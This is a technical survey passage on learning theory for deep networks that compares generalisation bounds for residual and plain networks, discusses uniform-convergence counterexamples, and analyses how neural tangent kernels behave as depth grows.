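Their doubts began with an experiment on MNIST. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 with 1,024 units per layer, using stochastic gradient descent with one example per step. Training stopped once the network classified 99% of its training examples with an output margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples n grew, the test error fell as n^(−0.43). But the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion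 to n. The spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a closely related one therefore grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error fell to about 37% of its former value, while these bounds became almost five times as large.

To show that the fault can lie with uniform convergence itself, Nagarajan and Kolter built a linear example. Each input has a signal part x_1 and a noise part x_2. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is a Gaussian vector in D dimensions with squared length about 32, independent of the label. A linear classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step on all n examples, which gives the weights

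w_1 = 2nu and w_2 = Σ y_i x_{2,i}

Suppose n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. On a new input, the signal contributes 4 to y times the output. The noise parts of the weights and the input are almost perpendicular, so they add only a random number of typical size 1, and the classifier is wrong on fewer than one new input in 10,000. On a training example, w_2 contains that example's own noise, which adds about 32, so y times the output is about 36 and the training error is zero.

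If we reverse the noise part of every training example but keep the signals and labels, the classifier's output multiplied by the label becomes about 4 − 32 = −28 on each example, so it gets every one wrong. The reversed dataset was exactly as likely to occur as the original. A uniform bound may ignore a small share of unlucky datasets, but it must ignore the same ones for every classifier, and most classifiers' reversed datasets are not among them. The bound must therefore cover a classifier that has almost no test error but 100% error on a dataset that the bound can't ignore. This makes the bound close to 1, even if the set of classifiers contains only those that this algorithm produces and all of them have tiny test errors.

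Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 units, and the two classes were points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As the number of training examples, n, grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell like n^(−0.5). They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label to match. The new dataset has the same distribution as the old one, but the network misclassified all of it. Its decision boundary lies between the spheres almost everywhere and bends around the individual training points.

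### How far the objection applies

This failure can't happen under the conditions of the theorem on gradient descent, so the counterexamples must violate one of them. Frei and colleagues bound the difference between training and test surrogate error in both directions, for every network in the neighbourhood of the initialisation. That difference is small with a fixed margin, enough examples and enough width, so uniform convergence provably works in that neighbourhood.

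In the linear example, the margin is too small for the guarantee to apply. Two inputs with the same noise and opposite labels are 4/√n apart, or about 0.7/√n after scaling to length one. Since the assumption requires inputs from different classes to be at least 5γ apart, γ is at most about 0.14/√n. The required number of examples, of order γ^(−8), is then more than six million times n⁴. No value of n satisfies this, because the required number grows faster than n.

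The spheres violate the assumption more directly, because scaling every input to length one puts both classes on the same sphere. Appending a constant coordinate of 1 before scaling fixes this. A reference function that depends only on the new coordinate then gives a margin of about 0.004, and the distance between the classes keeps any margin below 0.01. The theorem then applies, but it needs more than 10^16 examples. It gives no useful bound for the 65,000 used in the experiment, so the two results are compatible. They also show that a network can learn a task well with far fewer examples than this method of proof requires.

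Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, object that in such examples the learning problem changes with the size of the training set, a situation for which the classical notion of uniform convergence isn't defined. They extend the definition to cover it and confirm that uniform convergence fails for the learned predictor in two similar problems. Their remedy is to apply it to a different predictor Q that resembles the learned predictor h:

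gap of h = (test error of h − test error of Q) + gap of Q + (training error of Q − training error of h)

In the linear example above, Q could be the classifier without its noise part w_2. Q and h both have zero training error, and their test errors differ by less than one in 10,000. Since Q has few parameters, uniform convergence gives a good bound on its generalisation gap. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this simplified classifier, but argued that a bound for it would not fully explain why the original generalises. Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence is only part of the explanation, and use other arguments to compare h with Q. For linear regression with more parameters than examples, they take Q to be the predictor fitted to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels.

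The MNIST experiment is a more serious problem for applying the theorem to practical networks. For a fixed margin and target error, the distance that the theorem allows grows only like √log n, but in the experiment the distance grew like n^0.4 at a fixed width. If τ grows at that rate, the linear term τ√(m/n) falls only like n^(−0.1), so a thousand times as much data halves it. The error term, proportional to τ^(4/3), rises like n^0.53, so the whole bound eventually gets worse as the training set grows.

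Part of this growth probably comes from the noise in training on single examples, whereas the theorem is about full-batch gradient descent. With batches of 32, Nagarajan and Kolter found that the norm-based bounds fell like n^(−0.23), still more slowly than the test error, which fell like n^(−0.44). The distance also grew, like n^0.35, when they trained on the squared error, so the loss function isn't the cause. In earlier work, they had found that the distance from initialisation doesn't increase with width and even shrinks, which agrees with the theory.

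## How the guarantee compares with those for networks without skip connections

The closest comparison for the residual result is the theorem that Cao and Gu proved for plain networks. Both results use the same loss, random start, fixed output vector and margin assumption, and Frei and colleagues adapted their proof from the earlier one. The plain network computes x_l = σ(W_lᵀx_{l−1}) in each of its L hidden layers. To misclassify new examples with probability at most ε, it needs, ignoring logarithms,

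n ≥ L⁴ 4^L γ^(−2) ε^(−4)

m ≥ L^24 2^(8L) γ^(−8) ε^(−14)

Without skip connections, the requirements have the same powers of ε as for the residual network, but they depend much more strongly on depth, which enters the residual network's requirements only through logarithms. At L = 10, the factor L⁴4^L in the required number of examples is about 10^10, and the corresponding factor in the required width is about 10^48. Doubling the depth to 20 layers multiplies the required number of examples by about 17 million.

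The table compares the main steps of the two proofs when every weight matrix moves by at most τ. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Step of the proof | Plain network | Residual network, θ of order 1/L |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the product of the layers | L | 1 |
| Change in the signals | L^(3/2) τ | τ |
| Switched units per layer | L^(4/3) τ^(2/3) m | τ^(2/3) m |
| Lower bound on the last hidden layer's gradient | 2^(−L) γ √m E_S | γ² √m E_S |
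| Largest step size | 4^(−L) L^(−3) γ²/m | γ⁴/m |
| Gradient descent steps | L³ 16^L γ^(−4) ε^(−2) | γ^(−8) ε^(−2) |

In the first three rows, depth worsens the plain network's bounds by only a power of L. The exponential factors all come from the lower bound on the gradient.

(The printed requirements for plain networks are too small. If the gradient is at least B√m E_S, the conditions in the proof let the weights travel a distance of order 1/(B²ε√m), but the theorem uses a neighbourhood of radius 1/(Bε√m). With the larger radius, n has to be of order L²16^Lγ^(−4)ε^(−4) and m of order L^24 2^(16L) γ^(−16)ε^(−14). The residual proof needs γ^(−4)ε^(−4) and γ^(−16)ε^(−14) if one uses the improved gradient bound with γ in place of γ². The two results then differ only in their dependence on depth.)

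### Where the exponential factor comes from

The lower bound on the gradient requires a unit vector α that separates the two classes at the input of the last hidden layer. In a residual network, the first layer's α still separates the classes there, but in a plain network every layer replaces the signal, so the proof has to construct a new vector for each layer.

Cao and Gu send the vector through the same random weights as the signal, but without the ReLU: α̃_l = W_lᵀα̃_{l−1}. For one unit with weight vector w, symmetry gives

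E[(wᵀα)σ(wᵀx)] = ½ E[(wᵀα)(wᵀx)] = αᵀx/m

and the sum over m units is αᵀx. On average, therefore, the inner product survives the layer unchanged. The trouble is that the vector gets longer. Without a ReLU to offset the weights' variance of 2/m, the squared length of α̃ doubles in every layer, so the inner product falls by a factor of √2 once α̃ is rescaled to length one.

The proof uses an even more conservative bound that allows the squared length to quadruple, which halves the guaranteed margin at each layer and leaves 2^(−L)γ at the top. In a network as wide as the theorem requires, the squared length stays very close to its expected value. Using this fact would improve the factor to 2^(−L/2), which is still exponential in L.

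### Separating the data with the deep network's own features

Cao and Gu also prove a version with a different assumption. Let κ_l(x, x′) be the inner product of the signals that two inputs produce in layer l of an infinitely wide plain network with random weights. This function is the network's conjugate kernel. It compares signals, whereas the neural tangent kernel compares gradients. The alternative assumption is that a function of norm at most 1 in the space belonging to κ_{L−1} separates the classes with margin γ. The vector α then exists directly below the last hidden layer, so the proof does not have to carry it upwards. The lower bound on the gradient becomes γ√m E_S, and the requirements become

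n ≥ L⁴ γ^(−2) ε^(−4) and m ≥ L^24 γ^(−8) ε^(−14)

At L = 10 the factor in the number of examples is 10,000 instead of 10^10. (Cao and Gu's printed definition of the kernel lacks the factor of 2 that matches the variance of the weights. Without it the kernel would halve at every layer, and γ could hide an exponential dependence on depth.)

The size of the gap between the guarantees for plain and residual networks seems to depend on which features separate the data. But if the first layer's features separate the data with a margin, the deep features do too, and their margin is smaller by only a polynomial factor in the depth L.

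To see this, take non-negative weights q_i that add up to 1. By a standard minimax theorem, the largest margin that a unit vector can achieve on the signals x_{l,i} equals the smallest possible length of the weighted average Σ q_i y_i x_{l,i}. In a very wide network the square of this length is

Σ q_i q_j y_i y_j κ_l(x_i, x_j), summed over all pairs i, j

Each layer computes its kernel from the one below, κ_l = g(κ_{l−1}), where

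g(ρ) = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ))/π

All coefficients in the power series of g are non-negative. Let s be the value of κ_{l−1} for two perpendicular inputs. Expanding g around s expresses κ_l as g′(s)κ_{l−1} plus a remainder. The remainder is also a valid kernel, so it can only add to the squared length. Each layer therefore keeps at least a fraction g′(s) = 1 − arccos(s)/π of the squared margin. This fraction is 0.60 from the first layer to the second, then 0.66, then 0.71, and it approaches 1 as depth increases.

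Over the eight steps from layer 1 to layer 9, the shares of the squared margin kept at each step multiply to 0.081. The margin after the first layer is at least √2γ, so at least 0.40γ remains below the last hidden layer of a ten-layer network, compared with the 0.001γ guaranteed by Cao and Gu's construction. In deeper networks, the share kept at layer l is roughly 1 − 3/l, so the remaining margin falls like γL^(−3/2). A finite network reproduces these kernel values on the training examples well enough if its width is polynomial in L and 1/γ and logarithmic in n.

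With this margin and the corrected distance, the number of examples required under the original assumption is of order L⁸γ^(−4)ε^(−4). At ten layers, the factor due to depth drops from about 10^14 to about 4,000. The exponential dependence therefore came from the proof, and the remaining difference between the two kinds of network is that one bound is polynomial in depth and the other is logarithmic.

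### The reviewers' doubts

A reviewer of the paper by Frei and colleagues for NeurIPS 2019 found the extension to residual networks novel and the improvement non-trivial, but could not tell whether the improvement came from the skip connections or from a sub-optimal analysis of plain networks. The reviewer also asked whether any result shows that plain networks cannot avoid a stronger than logarithmic dependence on depth.

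Both theorems give sufficient widths, and a large sufficient width for plain networks does not show that a smaller one would fail. The published abstract's claim that the result provides "an explanation for why residual networks are preferable to non-residual ones" is therefore too strong, although the comparison itself is carefully worded as one between known bounds.

Another reviewer considered the optimisation part incremental because it follows the outline of the proof by Zhang, Yu and colleagues for residual networks with the squared loss. The reviewer also found the generalisation part unsurprising because it uses a standard Rademacher argument, and kept this assessment after the authors replied.

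The criticism is fair about the control of depth, which both proofs obtain by making θ small. However, the earlier theorem also holds for random labels, so it could not have led to a guarantee for new data. The later proof is new in combining Cao and Gu's margin assumption and surrogate error with scaled skip connections.

### Later bounds for plain networks

Upper bounds for plain networks have improved a great deal since. With a kernel margin of γ, Chen and colleagues need a width of order L^22/γ^8 for training, ignoring logarithms. Their bound on the generalisation gap after full-batch gradient descent is the smaller of two expressions, up to logarithms:

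4^L L² R √(m/n) and L^(3/2) R/√n + L^(11/3) R^(4/3)/m^(1/6)

Here R is of order 1/γ and describes how far the weights have to move. The second expression has no exponential factor, but its last term shrinks only if the network gets wider. In a network whose width is polylogarithmic in n, that term doesn't disappear as n grows, so the guarantee has to come from the first expression. The number of examples required then contains a factor of 16^L L⁴, which is about 10^16 at ten layers. According to this bound, the narrow networks that Chen and colleagues' analysis allows need exponentially more data as they get deeper.

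Stochastic gradient descent avoids the problem if it uses each training example only once. Every example is then new to the network at the moment it arrives, so the average error on arriving examples already estimates the error on new data. No uniform bound over a neighbourhood is needed. For a network chosen at random from those along the way, Chen and colleagues bound the expected classification error by

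8L²R²/n + 8 log(2/δ)/n + 24 ε′

where ε′ is the smallest training loss that the linear approximation can achieve within the allowed distance. The width is again polynomial in L and logarithmic in n, and ten layers cost a factor of 100 in the number of examples. This extends to deep networks a result that Ji and Telgarsky had proved for one hidden layer. It does not cover the usual practice of going through the training set many times.

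Li and colleagues removed the exponential factor for full-batch gradient descent. With its depth factor included, their bound on the average logistic loss on new data is of order

L⁶/(nγ²)

The main difficulty for Li and colleagues was to limit how far the network's output can move near initialisation for every possible input. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives a factor of about 33,000 for ten layers and 10^45 for a hundred. They begin with a finite set of N inputs and show that the signals for these inputs move by at most L²κ/√m, where κ = τ√m is the rescaled distance from initialisation. This requires a width of order L^10 κ² log N.

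They then extend the bound to all inputs using a net whose points lie 1/(C^L√m) apart, where C is the constant in the crude bound. This spacing offsets the bound's exponential factor, so an input that close to a net point produces signals within about 1/√m of that point's signals. The net has up to (1 + 2C^L√m)^d points, which is exponential in L, but the width depends only on the logarithm of this number, which is of order d(L + log m). The exponential factor therefore increases the width by no more than a factor of L. Frei and colleagues can use a coarser net because their layers are scaled.

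To bound the Rademacher complexity, Li and colleagues compare each network with the reference network from their training proof. The difference between the two activation patterns in a layer is a diagonal matrix with few non-zero entries. They write the change in the output as products containing these sparse matrices, whose norms they can bound because gradient descent stays close to the reference network. The resulting complexity has no explicit factor of L. Compared with Chen and colleagues, a sharper count of switched units reduces the linearisation error by a factor of L^(1/3), and the distance the weights travel falls from √L/γ to 1/γ. Because the error shrinks only as m^(−1/6), these small reductions lower the width needed for training from L^22/γ^8 to L^16/γ^8.

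The factor L⁶ in the final rate arises because the sharper generalisation inequality depends on the largest loss that any network in the neighbourhood can have on any input. This loss grows with depth, since outputs can change by as much as L²κ. In the residual model with θ of order 1/L, outputs change by at most a constant times κ. The same argument might therefore give a rate of 1/(nγ²) at any depth, but nobody seems to have carried it out.

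The closest of the earlier rates that Li and colleagues list is a 2025 result by Taheri and colleagues. It depends on n and γ in the same way but has a factor exponential in L. It also requires smooth activation functions and a width of order 1/γ^(6L+4). With ten layers and γ = 0.1, that width is 10^64, compared with 10^24 for L^16/γ^8.

The table collects the effect of depth on each guarantee, using the requirements as published.

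| Source | Training | Examples needed | Depth factor in the examples at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gu, first-layer features | Full batch | L⁴4^L γ^(−2) ε^(−4) | 10^10 |
| Cao and Gu, deep features | Full batch | L⁴ γ^(−2) ε^(−4) | 10⁴ |
| Chen and colleagues, width m | Full batch | L⁴16^L m γ^(−2) ε^(−2) | 10^16 |
| Chen and colleagues, very wide | Full batch | L³ γ^(−2) ε^(−2) | 1,000 |
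| Chen and colleagues | Each example once | L² γ^(−2) ε^(−1) | 100 |
| Li and colleagues | Full batch | L⁶ γ^(−2) ε^(−1) | 10⁶ |
| Frei and colleagues, residual | Full batch | γ^(−8) ε^(−4) | Logarithmic |

The rows do not all use the same margin. Both Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues use the kernel margin. By the calculation above, a first-layer margin of γ implies a kernel margin of at least order γL^(−3/2). Under the assumption of Frei and colleagues, the L⁶ in the rate of Li and colleagues therefore becomes L⁹ at worst.

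If the two margins are equal, the newer bound for plain networks requires fewer examples than the residual bound whenever the depth L is below 1/(γ√ε). For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this threshold is 100 layers, or about 20 if the residual proof uses the improved gradient bound. The plain network's advantage comes entirely from the better generalisation inequality, so it is not evidence against skip connections. It does show that comparing upper bounds from different years is an unreliable way to compare architectures.

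### Lower bounds in depth

Showing a real difference between architectures requires a proof that one of them fails. Such proofs exist for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by L weight matrices with no ReLU in between. These networks can represent only linear functions, but training them is still a non-convex problem. Shamir (2018) showed that gradient descent can need a number of steps exponential in L when each layer has a single unit. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2019) proved that gradient descent trains wide linear networks in polynomial time.

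*Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) shows that deep linear networks with Gaussian starting weights train extremely slowly if they are too narrow for their depth L. If no layer is wider than order L^(1−a), for some a between 0 and 1, and the expected squared output is at most polynomial in L, then with probability at least 0.9 the squared loss stays between 0.4‖Y‖² and 0.6‖Y‖² for a number of steps exponential in L^a, where Y contains the training targets. During those steps the network does little better than one that always outputs zero, which has a loss of 0.5‖Y‖². This holds even for exponentially large step sizes. A width slightly more than linear in L is enough for fast training, so the required width grows almost exactly linearly with depth.

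Signals can vanish in deep networks without skip connections because a long product of random numbers is typically much smaller than its average. In a layer of m units, suitably scaled Gaussian weights multiply a signal's squared length by a random factor with mean 1. The logarithm of this factor has a mean of about −1/m, because shrinking by a given percentage lowers the logarithm more than growing by the same percentage raises it. After L layers, the squared length is typically about exp(−L/m), although rare large values keep its average at 1. With 1,000 layers of ten units, a signal typically shrinks to less than 10^(−21) of its original length. The gradient for any layer contains the product of the other layers' weight matrices, so it is just as small.

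Hu and colleagues also analysed another remedy, orthogonal starting matrices, which multiply the length of every vector by the same factor. With these matrices, the width needed for fast training does not depend on L. With the best step size, the loss falls by a constant fraction per step, as fast as in ordinary linear regression. Narrow plain networks therefore fail because of the combination of Gaussian weights and depth.

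Under Gaussian weights, though, a width logarithmic in L is enough to keep signals in a linear residual network with θ of order 1/L from growing or shrinking by more than a constant factor. A linear network without skip connections, given the same random initialisation, needs a width almost proportional to L. This supports the claim of Frei and colleagues in a simpler setting, but the proven gap is between log L and roughly L, far smaller than a comparison with L^16 or 2^(8L) would suggest.

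No corresponding lower bound is known for ReLU classifiers under a margin assumption, and the results for linear networks concern training time, not the number of examples needed. The same shrinking also occurs in plain ReLU networks, where it is stronger. A random ReLU layer of m units multiplies a signal's squared length by a random factor with a relative standard deviation of √(5/m), so the typical squared length after L layers is about exp(−5L/(2m)) of its original value. With 1,000 layers of 100 units, the signal's typical length falls to about four millionths of its original value.

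*Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) proves that in a random plain ReLU network, the standard deviation of the kernel that governs training near initialisation grows exponentially with the ratio L/m. The average change in the kernel after the first step of stochastic gradient descent also grows exponentially with L/m. A proof that treats a plain network's kernel as fixed can therefore work only if the network is much wider than it is deep.

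## What the infinite-width kernel shows about depth

At infinite width, training depends only on a kernel that one can calculate exactly for both plain and residual networks, so comparing them doesn't require upper bounds. Huang, Tao and colleagues compared how the two kernels change with depth in *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?* (2020). They found that the plain network's kernel loses all information about the inputs, while the residual network's kernel keeps it. But they also found that the residual kernel for very deep networks is the same as the one for a single layer.

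### The neural tangent kernel

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the value at an input x from its similarity to the training inputs:

f(x) = Σ β_i k(x, x_i)

The coefficients β_i are chosen to make f match the labels. They solve Hβ = y, where H is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs and y is the vector of labels. In practice one often solves (H + λI)β = y instead, where a small λ discourages large coefficients.

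Training a network by gradient descent leads to the same formula. Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors and the steps are very small. In a short time dt, the weights move by −Σ (f(x_i) − y_i) ∇f(x_i) dt. The output at any input x changes by the inner product of this movement with ∇f(x), so

df(x)/dt = −Σ k(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i), where k(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

This k is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much the prediction at x changes when the network learns from x_i. If k(x, x_i) is zero, correcting the error at x_i does not change the prediction at x.

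The kernel of a finite network depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel converges to a deterministic function and stays constant throughout training. The training error along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ then shrinks like exp(−λt). A network whose output starts at zero converges to the kernel regression function with β = H^(−1)y.

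Jacot and colleagues assumed a smooth activation function and let the layers become wide one after another. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved a version of Jacot's result for ReLU networks of large but finite width. They also calculated the kernels of convolutional networks. These kernels can be strong classifiers. The kernel of an 11-layer network classified 77% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about six percentage points below the trained finite network.

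(With the starting weights of Frei and colleagues, gradients have length of order √m, so the kernel would grow in proportion to the width m. Work on kernels usually builds factors of 1/√m into the network to prevent this.)

### The plain kernel at great depth

Let ρ = xᵀx′ be the similarity of two unit-length inputs x and x′. In an infinitely wide plain network, layer l turns the similarity ρ_{l−1} between its incoming signals into ρ_l = g(ρ_{l−1}), starting from ρ_0 = ρ. The function g relates the conjugate kernels of successive layers and has slope g′(ρ) = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

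Divided by L so that k(x, x) = 1, the neural tangent kernel is

k_L(x, x′) = (1/L) Σ ρ_{l−1} g′(ρ_{l−1}) g′(ρ_l) ⋯ g′(ρ_{L−1}), summed over l = 1, …, L

In each term, ρ_{l−1} is the similarity of the signals entering layer l, and the product of the g′ factors is the similarity of the gradients backpropagated to it.

Every layer makes the signals from two inputs more alike. When the angle ω between the signals is small, one layer reduces it to about ω − ω²/(3π), so after l layers it is about 3π/l, whatever the starting angle. Two perpendicular inputs are about five degrees apart after 100 layers. The signals become almost identical, but the gradients do not, because they pass through many layers that each reduce their similarity slightly. Layer l multiplies this similarity by g′, which is about 1 − 3/l, and the product of these factors from layer l to layer L is about (l/L)³. As L grows, the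 average of (l/L)³ over all layers tends to the integral of t³ from 0 to 1, which is 1/4.

Huang and colleagues prove that this is the limit for any two distinct inputs:

k_L(x, x′) → 1/4 if x ≠ x′, and k_L(x, x) = 1

For inputs at least a fixed distance apart, the kernel's value differs from 1/4 by at most order 1/L times a power of log L. In the limit of infinite depth, the kernel therefore has the same value for two different photographs of the same ship as for a photograph of a ship and one of an aeroplane.

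Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, had already shown that plain kernels become trivial with depth for every starting variance. The usual variance of 2/m for ReLU networks lies on a boundary called the edge of chaos, where the collapse is slowest. In the other cases they studied, the collapse is exponentially fast in L.

### Regression with the collapsed kernel

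A small calculation by Huang and colleagues shows what the limit means for learning. Take n distinct training inputs whose labels add up to zero, such as equal numbers of +1 and −1. The kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 1/4 everywhere else, so

H + λI = (3/4 + λ) I + (1/4) J

where J is the matrix of ones. Since the labels balance, Jy = 0, and the coefficients are simply β = y/(3/4 + λ). They add up to zero as well.

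At a training input x_j, the predictions from all the 1/4 entries cancel and only the extra 3/4 on the diagonal remains:

f(x_j) = (3/4) β_j = 3y_j/(3 + 4λ)

At a new input x*, every kernel value is 1/4, so

f(x*) = (1/4) Σ β_i = 0

With 200 examples, balanced labels and λ = 0.0005, the function outputs ±0.9993 on the training set, always with the right sign, and exactly zero everywhere else. More data do not help. If the labels are unbalanced and λ is zero, the prediction at every new input is Σ y_i/(n + 3), which is close to the average label, so the function assigns every new input to the more common class.

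With this kernel, true labels are no easier to learn than random ones. Arora and colleagues' bound for one hidden layer distinguishes the two by the quantity yᵀH^(−1)y, but here that quantity is 4n/3 for every balanced labelling. The largest possible margin on the training set is also the same for every balanced labelling, √(3/(4n)). Guarantees based on a kernel margin require the margin to stay fixed as n grows, but for an infinitely deep plain network it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

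### The residual kernel

The residual network of Huang and colleagues has two weight matrices in each branch:

x_0 = Ax/√m

x_l = x_{l−1} + (θ/√m) V_l σ(√(2/m) W_l x_{l−1}), for l = 1, …, L

f(x) = vᵀx_L

All entries are initially standard Gaussian. Training changes the middle layers' matrices W_l and V_l but not A or v. The random signs in V_l make the branch outputs average to zero, so a signal's squared length grows by a factor of only about 1 + θ² per layer. It therefore stays bounded as depth L grows for θ up to order 1/√L, unlike in the model of Frei and colleagues.

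The main theorem is for θ = 1/L. In one layer the similarity of two signals changes by at most θ² = 1/L², so over all L layers it changes by at most 1/L. Every branch therefore receives almost the same pair of signals. It adds θ²g(ρ) to the kernel through V_l and θ²ρg′(ρ) through W_l, and the later layers leave these contributions almost unchanged. The sum of L equal contributions, divided by its value for identical inputs, is

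k(x, x′) = (g(ρ) + ρg′(ρ))/2 = (√(1 − ρ²) + 2ρ(π − arccos ρ))/(2π)

The depth cancels out, leaving exactly the kernel of a one-layer residual network. Huang and colleagues prove that the L-layer kernel differs from this one by at most order 1/L. A very deep network of this kind learns like many one-layer networks that take the same input and have their outputs added together.

The table compares the kernels at three levels of input similarity. Its last row comes from evaluating the same kernel formula numerically at θ = 1/√L. Huang and colleagues plotted this case but left it out of their theorem because the limit is complicated.

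| Network | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 layers | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Plain, infinitely deep | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Residual, θ = 1/L, infinitely deep | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Residual, θ = 1/√L, infinitely deep | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

Even at ten layers, the plain kernel separates similar from dissimilar inputs far less clearly than either residual kernel does at infinite depth.

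### Experiments with the kernels

Huang and colleagues tested the kernels on distinguishing the digits 0 and 8 in MNIST, and aeroplanes and ships in CIFAR-10. They trained kernel regression with λ = 0.1/n on 200 or 2,000 images, half from each class, and tested it on 2,000 others. They repeated each experiment 20 times at depths from 1 to 2,000. The training error was zero in every run, so any difference in test accuracy was a difference in generalisation.

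Depth hardly affected the accuracy of either residual kernel (θ = 1/L or θ = 1/√L), but the plain kernel became markedly less accurate as depth increased. With 200 training images and 1,000 or more layers, the plain kernel's accuracy was close to chance on both tasks.

A larger training set can support a deeper plain kernel because the kernel loses its information gradually. At depth L, the part of the kernel that still depends on which two inputs are compared is of order 1/L. Summed over n training examples, this part is of order n/L, and its effect depends on how large it is relative to the extra 3/4 that the kernel has only when an example is compared with itself. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) likewise finds that scaling the depth suitably with the size of the dataset can stabilise the output of very deep plain networks.

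A prediction close to zero can still have the right sign, so the theorem does not by itself imply accuracy near chance at 1,000 layers. At that depth, the kernel values for similarities of −0.5 and 0.5 differ by less than 0.001, and rounding errors may have hidden part of that difference.

On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 training images, depth had a small effect on the accuracy of the residual kernels too. With the smaller branches (θ = 1/L), accuracy was highest at two layers, fell slightly and was stable from nine layers on. With the larger branches (θ = 1/√L), it rose slightly until about 15 layers and then stayed level.

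### What the comparison says about real networks

Comparing the architectures' infinite-width limits gives stronger evidence than the earlier comparison of sufficient widths, because both limits are exact. Huang and colleagues described the earlier theory of residual networks, including Frei and colleagues' theorem, as "only loosely related to the generalization abilities of residual networks". Their own result shows that very deep plain networks in the near-initialisation regime fail to generalise, however wide they are.

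The kernel result explains only why depth does no harm. If an infinitely deep residual network has the same kernel as a one-layer network, there is no reason to build the deeper one. But practical residual networks often improve with depth, as Huang and colleagues point out. Frei and colleagues' proof has the same limitation because it relies on the first layer's features.

Deep plain networks also perform better than the kernel predicts. Hayou and colleagues trained plain networks on MNIST by ordinary stochastic gradient descent and by kernel training, which replaces the network with its linear approximation. At 30 layers, both worked if the starting weights were on the edge of chaos. At 300 layers, kernel training gave about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten digits, while ordinary training still succeeded. The real network must therefore have moved far enough from its linear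 approximation to learn what the fixed kernel could not.

The collapse occurs only in the limit of infinite depth, and at any finite depth the two architectures have more in common. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Belfer, Geifman and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks*, showed that both kernels can represent the same set of functions. In both cases the eigenvalues for patterns of frequency k fall like k^(−d), but the kernels differ in how large a weight change a given function requires. Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks*, found that skip connections also barely change the rate at which the eigenvalues fall in convolutional networks. However, they give a better-conditioned kernel matrix at finite depth, so gradient descent converges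 faster.

### Skip connections are not enough

If a residual network's branches are too large, its kernel collapses like that of a plain network. *Branch Scaling Manifests as Implicit Architectural Regularization for Improving Generalization* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses almost the same network as Huang and colleagues did, with θ = L^(−a). If θ is constant (a = 0), the normalised kernel again tends to 1/4 for distinct inputs, and the prediction error does not go to zero however many examples there are. The limit is also 1/4 when a = 1/4, but the kernel approaches it extremely slowly. In the paper's calculations for random pairs of points on a sphere, the kernel was close to 1/4 only at around 200,000 layers.

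For a between 1/2 and 1, excluding 1/2 itself, Yu and colleagues prove that the network generalises well. They consider regression with noisy labels on a sphere in d dimensions, and describe the smoothness of the true function by a number s, measured relative to the one-layer kernel. If training stops at the right time, the average squared distance from the true function is at most of order

n^(−sd/((s+1)d − 1))

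No method can achieve a better rate for all functions of that smoothness. For d = 3 and s = 1 the exponent is −3/5, so ten times as much data reduces the error to about a quarter. Early stopping is necessary because the network would otherwise fit the noise. The guarantee holds for sufficiently deep networks, but here too the rate is the same as with one layer.

Experimental results are less clear for the boundary case a = 1/2. On a synthetic problem with 160 training examples, Yu and colleagues found that the test error of the kernel with θ = 1/√L rose at large depths, whereas Huang and colleagues saw stable accuracy on images. The limiting kernel does not collapse at this scaling, as the table shows. *Stable ResNet* likewise shows that scaling the branches prevents the kernel's eigenvalues other than the largest from decaying to zero as depth grows, as they would without scaling.

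Yu and colleagues also trained a 34-layer convolutional residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared a version with neither scaling nor normalisation, one with θ = 1/L and one with batch normalisation. All three reached nearly 100% training accuracy. Test accuracy was lowest for the version with neither, higher with scaling and slightly higher again with batch normalisation. This fits the theory, but a network of ordinary width trained with Adam may be far from its infinite-width limit, so a different mechanism could explain the result.

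Huang and colleagues' choice to train only the middle layers also matters here. Before normalisation, their kernel at θ = 1/L is approximately 2/L for identical inputs, so it tends to zero as the depth L grows. If the outer layers were trained too, their contribution would dominate that of the middle layers.

### When the width is finite

Huang and colleagues take the width to infinity before the depth. This order is a serious restriction for plain networks, because the random variation of the kernel depends on the ratio of depth to width. It matters less for residual networks, since *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) shows that at θ = 1/√L the similarities between signals have the same limit whether width or depth grows first.

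Plain and residual networks also differ in the width known to guarantee that, for a given pair of inputs, the kernel at initialisation is within a relative error ε of its limit. For plain networks, the known bound is of order L⁶ε^(−4), up to logarithmic factors. For their residual network with θ = 1/L, Huang and colleagues need only order ε^(−4) log L. The theorem of Frei and colleagues has the same logarithmic dependence on depth, also because the residual branches are small. At θ = 1/√L, the bound of Huang and colleagues has an additional factor of L.

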